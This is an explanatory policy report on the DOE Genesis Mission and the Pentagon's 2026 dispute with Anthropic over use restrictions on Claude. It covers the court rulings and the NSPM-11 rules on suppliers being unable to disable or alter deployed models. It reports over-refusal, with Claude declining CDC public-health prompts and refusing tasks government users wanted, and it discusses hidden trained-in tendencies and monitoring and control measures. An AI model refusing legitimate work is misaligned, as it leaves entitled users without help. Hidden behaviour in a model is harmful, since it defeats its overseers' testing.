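In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the model developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, cloud and hardware suppliers such as Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Dell, the data company Palantir, and start-ups such as Periodic Labs. The announcement gives almost no terms beyond a promise that any products will be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they will not depend on one maker's technology. FedScoop reports that the start-up Radical AI negotiated a customised version, so the terms may vary between organisations.

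Companies and universities can also join the Genesis Mission Consortium, which had about 70 members by November 2026. IFP says members are expected to contribute computing, tokens, expertise or other in-kind help in return for access to the department's data, experts and facilities, including its supercomputers and instruments. Google, for example, offers AlphaFold, its software for predicting protein structures. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison 2026), the effort can draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, including some from the private sector.

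FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion and about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. The companies are giving computing, model access and tokens, so their contribution probably costs them less than its stated value.

### Results and money by late 2026

According to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at national laboratories. It then offered about $293 million to teams drawn from laboratories, universities and companies, and received more than 5,000 proposals. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The largest award is $60 million over three years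 for nuclear energy.

Most of the awards went to small teams in July 2026, and the department's sample contract schedules a review after six months to decide whether a project continues. The first reviews are unlikely before January 2027, so it is too early to judge the science. After a year, the department could show mostly infrastructure: the gateway, the single login, and hundreds of datasets prepared for use with AI. Gil told FedScoop that a huge amount of data work remained and that the laboratories still had instruments to upgrade.

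He also said that funding was limiting the mission. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an executive order cannot create money or legal authority, and Congress has been cautious. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2027 to fund an office of AI and quantum computing that would support Genesis, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work. That is less than a fifth of what companies have committed, although their commitments may cover several years.

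Most of the money so far has come from the department's ordinary budget, according to IFP. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. He may be right if the laboratories are mainly continuing old projects under a new name, but then less of the programme is new. Critics quoted in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) find the mission's ambitions hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies.

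### Who owns a discovery

The Department of Energy published model contracts for the funded teams in July 2026 as *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The contracts do not govern the companies' memoranda, and teams can negotiate some of the terms, but the contracts show what the department considers a fair division.

| Asset | Who owns it | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
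| An invention by a funded team member | The member that made it | A free, permanent licence, and a limited power to make the owner license others |
| New data and models | Whoever developed them, jointly if several did | Unlimited rights at once under open terms, or after a period of protection (five years in one template) under proprietary terms |
| An existing model that a team fine-tunes (trains further) | Negotiable: the party that did the training, both parties, or a split between code and weights | A permanent licence to the new work, subject to any protection period and to the original model's licence |
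| A partner's original model | The partner | Use for the project only |

Suppose a start-up and a national laboratory fine-tune a commercial model on the laboratory's battery data, and the model suggests a chemical that makes batteries last longer. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law, so supplying the model does not by itself give its developer ownership of the discovery. If the start-up's chemists can show that they made the invention, the start-up can patent it and keep the profits, but the government can use it without paying. If the laboratory's staff made it, the laboratory's contract applies, but the start-up gets an option to negotiate an exclusive licence.

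The start-up must manufacture the battery substantially in the United States, unless it persuades the department that this isn't commercially feasible. If it breaks this rule, it can lose the patent without compensation. If it fails to develop the invention, the government can "march in" and license somebody else. Congress created this power in 1980, but no federal agency used it in the following four decades.

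The contracts give the laboratory's data more protection. Teams may use only approved outside services, with controls that stop the provider from keeping the data or training on it. A developer that only sells access through such a service should therefore learn little from the data, but one that joins the team as a partner can negotiate to own the fine-tuned weights.

The public's position is weakest after a project ends, because the team then needs a separate licence to keep using a partner's original model. A fine-tuned model is an altered copy of the original, so a laboratory could own the improvements but have no right to run the fine-tuned model.

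Security rules restrict who can take part. Foreign organisations need a waiver, and the contracts bar companies under the control of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus. For two years after a project ends, participants need the department's permission to share non-public results with foreign-controlled organisations. Releases to the general public under a free licence are exempt, so a team may be able to publish a model that it could not license privately to a French company without permission. Export controls still apply, and if a model could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the parties must test it for misuse before releasing it.

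### The case for partnership, and the doubts

The main attraction of commercial models is speed. The technology industry has spent more than $100 billion on new data centres, according to IFP, and a science ministry cannot match that. If the department began training a frontier model now, the model might be out of date before chemists could use it. The gateway lets them start with a commercial model without waiting for a purchase order. Federal scientists can also learn from companies that are ahead of them in using AI for research.

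The same convenience could make the laboratories dependent. OpenAI's pause of its British data-centre project showed how little a government can do when a company changes its mind about a voluntary plan. Free tokens may also get scientists used to a product whose price later rises. The department's gateway offers a choice of models, and the department has its own supercomputers. These reduce the risk for researchers who put questions to a general-purpose model, since they can switch easily. But a team that has spent a year fine-tuning one company's model would have to repeat the training on another, which it could do only if it had kept the data.

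IFP also warns against simply giving public money, data and expertise to industry. Google DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaFold on a public archive of protein structures that Brookhaven National Laboratory started. The company made AlphaFold's predictions free to everyone, which helped scientists around the world, but in 2024 it released the trained weights of a successor, AlphaFold 3, for non-commercial use only. The public had helped pay for the archive but had no say in either decision.

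Defenders of private ownership argue that an invention helps nobody until somebody pays to turn it into a product, and that companies won't pay without exclusive rights. This argument is persuasive for a battery that needs a factory, but less so for datasets and models, which other researchers could use straight away.

### A publicly owned alternative

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing, data and software. It would have used some commercial capacity, but a public body would have decided who got access and on what terms. Companies have now committed close to that much to Genesis, and a government whose legislature is reluctant to pay would understandably prefer their offer. Lazar and Pascal's "public option", which includes publicly funded work on AGI itself, would cost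 far more.

IFP suggests a cheaper middle course, in which the department would leave most models to industry and build its own only where doing so adds something, for instance because the weights are open or the model draws on knowledge that only the laboratories have. One of the sample agreements already commits the parties to publishing their data, code and weights under an open-source licence. A laboratory could keep using such a model after its partners left, provided the team had not built it on someone else's closed model. It would probably be narrower than a frontier model, but that matters less for a tool that only has to predict how a fusion plasma behaves.

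### Civilian and weapons research on one platform

Public ownership would not settle the objection that Genesis mixes civilian science with weapons work. The Department of Energy is also responsible for America's nuclear warheads. Its nuclear-security chief, Brandon Williams, has said AI will help with tasks "from modernizing our nuclear deterrent to safeguarding critical infrastructure" (Control Design, *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*). Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) list national security as one of the mission's three pillars, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum orders Genesis to serve it.

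Scientists who join to work on fusion could end up improving tools that weapons designers also use, and secrecy rules could spread from weapons work to civilian research that depends on foreign colleagues. However, the laboratories have long done both kinds of work, and the order requires the platform to follow classification rules, so civilian researchers can use the same computers as weapons researchers without gaining access to classified information.

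That addresses concerns about secrecy better than concerns about consent. The prohibited-uses clause in the sample data-use agreement requires only that people use the project's models in line with the law and "U.S. national security requirements". A university or company that objected to weapons work could not rely on that clause to keep a jointly made model from being used for it. It would need a restriction elsewhere, most likely in the original model's licence, which the developer writes.

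## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic included such restrictions in its terms for the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, to use its Claude models. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop the last two restrictions, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and defence contractor, when it could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The courts are still deciding how much of the government's response was lawful.

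### How Claude reached the military

Anthropic first reached military users through other companies. In November 2024 it announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on the data company Palantir's platform, with Amazon supplying the computing. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin based the order mostly on facts that neither side disputed, so it is a good guide to the negotiations.

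The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many agencies, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's restrictions applied throughout, and the Pentagon recorded no concern that they made the company a security risk.

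Claude Gov had fewer limits than the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic runs safeguards on the commercial version that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored prompts for risk. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Its usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

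Those two prohibitions were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Each new version had to pass tests by the Pentagon and outside cloud companies before anyone could use it in operations. The Pentagon had much more control than a customer who rents a model over the internet, though the model still came with whatever behaviors Anthropic had trained into it.

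### Refusals on record

The best-documented case of Claude refusing government work involved public health, not weapons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Commercial models often decline detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, even from people whose job is to study them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

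The appeals court in Washington later took such refusals more seriously. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court cited restrictions encoded in Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Both points are fair. The refusals show that a model can fail a legitimate user without warning. The CDC's experience shows that the supplier may be willing to fix the problem, but a fix that takes weeks is little use in the middle of an operation.

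The Pentagon also complained about a remark by an Anthropic executive. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, the executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, or that the work was legal or right. Anthropic did nothing to stop Claude's use in the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

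### The all-lawful-uses clause

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every department contract for AI services.

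Under this clause, a supplier can object to a use only because it is illegal, not because it is dangerous or unwise, and the government's own lawyers make the first judgment about legality. If the law changes, the permitted uses change with it, without renegotiation. The clause therefore limits use only as far as the law does. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. On surveillance, agencies can buy personal information from commercial brokers when they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain it.

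Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Lin describes the private talks as respectful. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

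Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from certain contracts on national-security grounds, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

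### The directives and the two designations

President Trump answered on social media the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with it. Read literally, this ban meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a ban.

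Agencies began to comply within hours, and the dispute over the Pentagon's contract affected officials and scientists who had no part in it. The GSA withdrew Claude from a shared government platform, and the Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two procurement laws, known as section 3252 and section 4713. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Claude. The analysis supporting the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

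Lin's March opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, says the Pentagon had never applied the section 3252 label to an American company. Officials also did not behave as if they were dealing with a saboteur. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notices, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

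### The case for the Pentagon

The democratic argument against such limits is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which funds them and sets their legal limits. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful military action overrides both. Other companies might forbid other actions for worse reasons, and an army with ten AI suppliers could have to check ten private lists of banned uses before an operation. Amodei accepted part of this argument and said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

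The practical argument is that military tools have to work under pressure. If a ship uses AI to help shoot down incoming missiles and has only seconds to respond, the crew may want the system to choose targets and fire by itself, which might count as a fully autonomous weapon. They need to know beforehand whether the model will do this. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the exclusions. Lin regarded this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say in operations. A commander might still reasonably object to depending on a phone call.

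Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of essential military AI taking the business while keeping control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon damaged this case by exaggerating it. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it could not access deployed models, he wrote only about the danger from future updates. The government eventually said real-time access was not its true concern.

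The remaining worry about updates is more plausible, because a developer could train a hidden tendency into its next model and testing might not reveal it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. But every frontier model is opaque in this way, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'.

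### The case for Anthropic

Amodei argued that today's models are "not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a human in the loop, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026). A developer sees its models fail in ways that a customer may not, and a mistaken attack cannot be undone. This is a good reason for caution, but only while models remain unreliable. They are improving quickly, and at some point one may make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier does. Somebody then has to decide that the exclusion should end, and the Pentagon has a reasonable claim to make that decision because it tests weapons constantly.

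The argument about surveillance still holds as models improve, and may become stronger. Governments and data brokers already have information on where people go, what they buy and whom they know. Much of it was harmless because no agency had enough staff to put it together for millions of people. AI can do that cheaply, producing what Amodei called "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". If the law allows this only because legislators never expected it to be possible, a promise to obey the law gives little protection. Anthropic also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

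The Pentagon can answer that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it. That is the better long-term remedy, but it may take years. Until then, a contractual restriction may be the only thing stopping a programme that voters would reject if they knew about it.

Anthropic could have a strong legal case even if it was wrong about weapons or surveillance. A seller can normally decline a buyer's terms and leave the buyer to go elsewhere. Anthropic had announced its restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she objected to punishment that went far beyond losing the contract.

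Anthropic drew support from people and groups with little else in common. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former civilian heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The civil-liberties concern extends beyond AI, because if a government can call a supplier a national-security threat after a public argument, other companies will learn to keep quiet, including those best placed to know how the government uses their products.

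### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them, the 2018 act containing section 4713, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Lin, a trial judge in California, suspended the president's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

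The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Whether the statute covers Anthropic's conduct | No, because nothing suggested that it would commit sabotage | Yes, because training restrictions into Claude "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |
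| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | A chance to reply afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about hostile interference with military technology. Lin concluded that it covers covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

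Section 4713 covers "any person", and its list of covered acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that someone can manipulate a product without intending harm, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. According to MeriTalk, he reasoned that Anthropic could and would train Claude to hold the Pentagon to its contract terms, so officials had grounds to fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but said the broader statute did not require one.

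Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by looking at the words before it, a common method in American law. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, she argued, the phrase should cover only manipulation that is also hostile or deceptive. She wrote that on the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

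The majority's interpretation could cover very ordinary products. The National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay, or if it sends out updates. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. However, the court accepted that examining Claude's uses system by system would be slow and expensive, and many agencies could make the same argument about their own software.

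The wording of the statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Both courts asked whether Anthropic's public statements had caused the government to act. Lin relied on the language of the president's and Hegseth's posts, the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum, and the fact that the government acted a day after Amodei's public refusal. The Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions since 2024 without calling them a security risk. Katsas emphasised that it had also tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy, and had kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. In his view, what had changed was Anthropic's refusal of the clause.

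Both courts could be partly right, because they were judging different measures. Anthropic's refusal of the clause is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing regulator had to stop using it or why a boot manufacturer should. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those wider bans, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing. The finding is less certain for the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, because either a real worry about reliability or a wish to punish Anthropic could have led to that decision.

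The courts also differed on how much procedure matters. Lin found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards that Congress put in section 3252. The wrong official had assessed the risk, and that official, Michael, was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth wrote to six congressional committees but left out the discussion of less drastic options that the statute requires. Lin thought that if Anthropic had been given a chance to reply, it could have cleared up the mistaken belief that it had a back door into deployed models. According to Anthropic's later petition, the D.C. Circuit majority treated procedural failings under the separate statute before it as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

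Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no constitutional authority to issue his ban, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C.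 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the department, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. The standard contract clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", and a contractor may not know whether this includes an accounting program that uses Claude. Some may stop using Claude altogether to be safe, which would partly bring about the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

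### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that, like Anthropic, it had red lines on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce them by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety systems, and involving staff with security clearances. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

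In a leaked memorandum to employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised for the message, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #159*. He had a point about the contract, since a promise to respect existing law does little where that law is too permissive. The added wording on purchased data answers some of this criticism, though the word "intentional" leaves room for argument. OpenAI may have more technical control than Anthropic had, because a company that runs the safety systems around a cloud model can block a request, while Anthropic could not even see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a supplier might interfere with its operations, OpenAI's terms do not obviously remove it. OpenAI's acceptance of the principle that the law sets the limits seems to have been the difference that mattered.

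In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks. Hegseth's January order suggests that all of them accepted lawful use as the standard. Some of the eight, such as Nvidia and Oracle, mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the Pentagon has fewer than eight independent suppliers of frontier models to choose from.

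Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose. The budget office already requires agencies to obtain a supplier's usage policy, and the clause would let them override it. Most office work would not noticeably change. The clause could matter if a benefits agency wanted to use a model for decisions that the model's developer considers too risky to automate, because the developer would have given up its right to object.

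### Bargaining power and the value of competition

The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic because it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, so most of the threat came from what the government could do to its other business. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the bans, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

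Anthropic had bargaining power because the Pentagon relied on Claude. The company was the first developer to put a frontier model on classified networks, and the Pentagon could not quickly replace the systems it had built around Claude. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, which suggests that the government still needed it. In June, Michael said that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company that relied on defence contracts would probably have accepted the clause.

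Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth could tell Amodei that other suppliers were willing, and OpenAI proved him right within days. Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to spend months changing systems, but it did not stop the government from obtaining AI for the excluded uses. Anthropic therefore had less than a veto. It could withhold its own product, but it had no technical means of stopping an operation already using Claude.

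This is reassuring if the main danger is a company dictating to an elected government. It is less reassuring for someone the government might wrongly surveil, because a restriction hardly protects that person if one company keeps it and its rivals drop it. Developers could protect the public more by all keeping the same limits, but they would then have the collective power over the state that Hegseth objected to. The all-lawful-uses clause prevents such shared limits, since a company must give up its own to compete for Pentagon business.

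Switching also depends on the alternatives being nearly as good. In 2026 several companies had models that could do most of the same work, so the Pentagon could do without any one of them. If one developer had a large lead, perhaps because it alone had built AGI, and it refused a government request, the government could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. That would give the developer far more bargaining power and the government a much stronger motive to take control of the company.

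## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security

On 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, President Trump made the Pentagon's position in that dispute general policy. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) sets rules for how the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national-security role buy, test and control AI. It binds companies only through the contracts those agencies offer.

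Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees it as a way to manage dependence on a technology the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The government can't build its own frontier models, so it uses contracts to get some of the control an owner would have.

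### Pillars, suppliers and penalties

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) groups its policy under four "pillars". Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models without delay. Under "adaptation", they must start from commercial or open-source products, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out. "Assurance" requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also contains the no-disable rule, under which no company may switch off, degrade or change a deployed system without government approval. "Accountability" forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

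The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies until 3 October to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in models from several companies. The Pentagon has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A second supplier reduces an agency's dependence on the first only if the agency can move work between them. The Pentagon was still replacing Claude in June, months after the break with Anthropic, so an agency is much safer if it has an alternative running before it needs to switch.

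Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the pillars. This extends to subcontracts, so it also covers companies that sell through a partner, as Anthropic first did through Palantir. Agencies could already end most contracts "for convenience", even if the supplier had done nothing wrong. The memorandum makes ending them mandatory in these cases, but it doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern or whether openly declining a contract term counts. It also gives the company no hearing. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to translate the pillars into contract requirements, which would at least give suppliers specific terms to accept or reject.

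An agency head can waive the termination rule for up to a year if national security makes the relationship necessary, and must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum contains no requirement to tell Congress and no rule on whether an agency can renew a waiver. Breaking Defense points out that the clause could let agencies keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was using when Trump signed the memorandum. A company that agencies cannot easily replace therefore keeps some bargaining power, even under a rule written with that company in mind.

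Wanting many suppliers is also in tension with expelling those that disagree. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

### How the no-disable rule could work

The rule is unusual because it covers what a company can do as well as what it does. A supplier that promises never to switch off a model, but still could, would not satisfy a strict reading of the rule. However, the memorandum lets agencies comply "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause might forbid the act without removing the ability. To remove the ability, an agency would need roughly three kinds of technical measures.

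The government would start by running its own copy of the model. The developer would deliver the weights to computers on a closed network, so that it had no connection through which to cut off access. The software could not depend on checking a licence with the developer's servers, because the developer could use that check to disable it. A cloud company operating the computers would also be a commercial entity able to turn them off. Strict compliance might therefore require government-run computers, and the memorandum orders a plan for high-security computing facilities.

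The agency would then freeze the version it had tested. It can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check the code each time the model loads. It would also have to freeze the filters and standing instructions around the model, because changing either can change how the model behaves without changing the weights. Some of the necessary record-keeping has begun. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in effect since 8 September, that requires software teams to record which models and versions they use.

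Updates would go to a separate test system first. Officials would try the new version on the agency's own tasks, approve or reject it, and keep the old version in case they needed to go back to it. Testing can miss a hidden flaw, but the developer could no longer introduce one through an update that officials hadn't tested and approved.

Claude Gov already worked much like this. OpenAI's plan to keep control of its safety systems in the cloud fits the rule less well, because OpenAI could prevent use by blocking requests. The plan and the rule are compatible only if the government approves the blocking rules in advance or interprets the memorandum loosely.

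The memorandum also leaves unclear whether a trained-in refusal breaks the rule. A model that declines a task prevents that use, but if the agency tested and accepted the model, the company no longer exercises any power over it. An agency that wanted fewer refusals could cite the requirement that AI be "steerable", which the memorandum defines as allowing a system's internal behaviour to be shaped towards given objectives.

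The rule makes faults slower to fix. If a developer discovers that its model misreads a certain kind of satellite image, it can correct the commercial version that night, but on a classified network it has to warn the agency, deliver a new version and wait for approval. Meanwhile, officers may keep relying on the faulty version, and the developer may not know what they are using it for. Some delay is sensible, because a hurried fix could break something else during an operation. But both sides want the fault corrected, so a fast approval procedure would solve most of the problem.

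Misuse is harder to address. If an agency used a model to track lawful protesters, the developer would need permission to intervene from the government doing the tracking. Because the memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", the system could still be stopped, but only by officials.

### What the Biden-era policy prohibited

NSPM-11 rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance". The full title of the Biden memorandum, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* reproduces, joined using AI for national security with "fostering the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of the technology. Its companion, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, listed things agencies could not do with AI. These included:

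- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights;
- inferring someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
- removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

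The published text of NSPM-11 has no comparable list. Its three prohibitions, on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, cover broader subjects but are much less specific. An officer planning a strike could have checked the old rule on casualty estimates, but the new pillars contain nothing that concrete. There may be more detail in the classified annex and the separate policy on governing AI in national-security systems, both of which the memorandum ordered by 3 September. The policy is meant to resemble the civilian rules in M-25-21 where appropriate.

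Commentators disagree about how much changed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Horowitz finds more continuity than change, because both Biden and Trump kept humans responsible for the use of AI. Nguyen points to a change in testing. Under Biden, frontier models went to a civilian standards body on a voluntary basis, while NSPM-11 moves testing into the national-security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds that NSPM-11 and an order Trump signed three days earlier, on reviewing models before release, are more careful than his previous directives.

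These judgments are compatible because the administration became more worried about unreliable AI and uncooperative suppliers and also dropped specific limits on what officials may do.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

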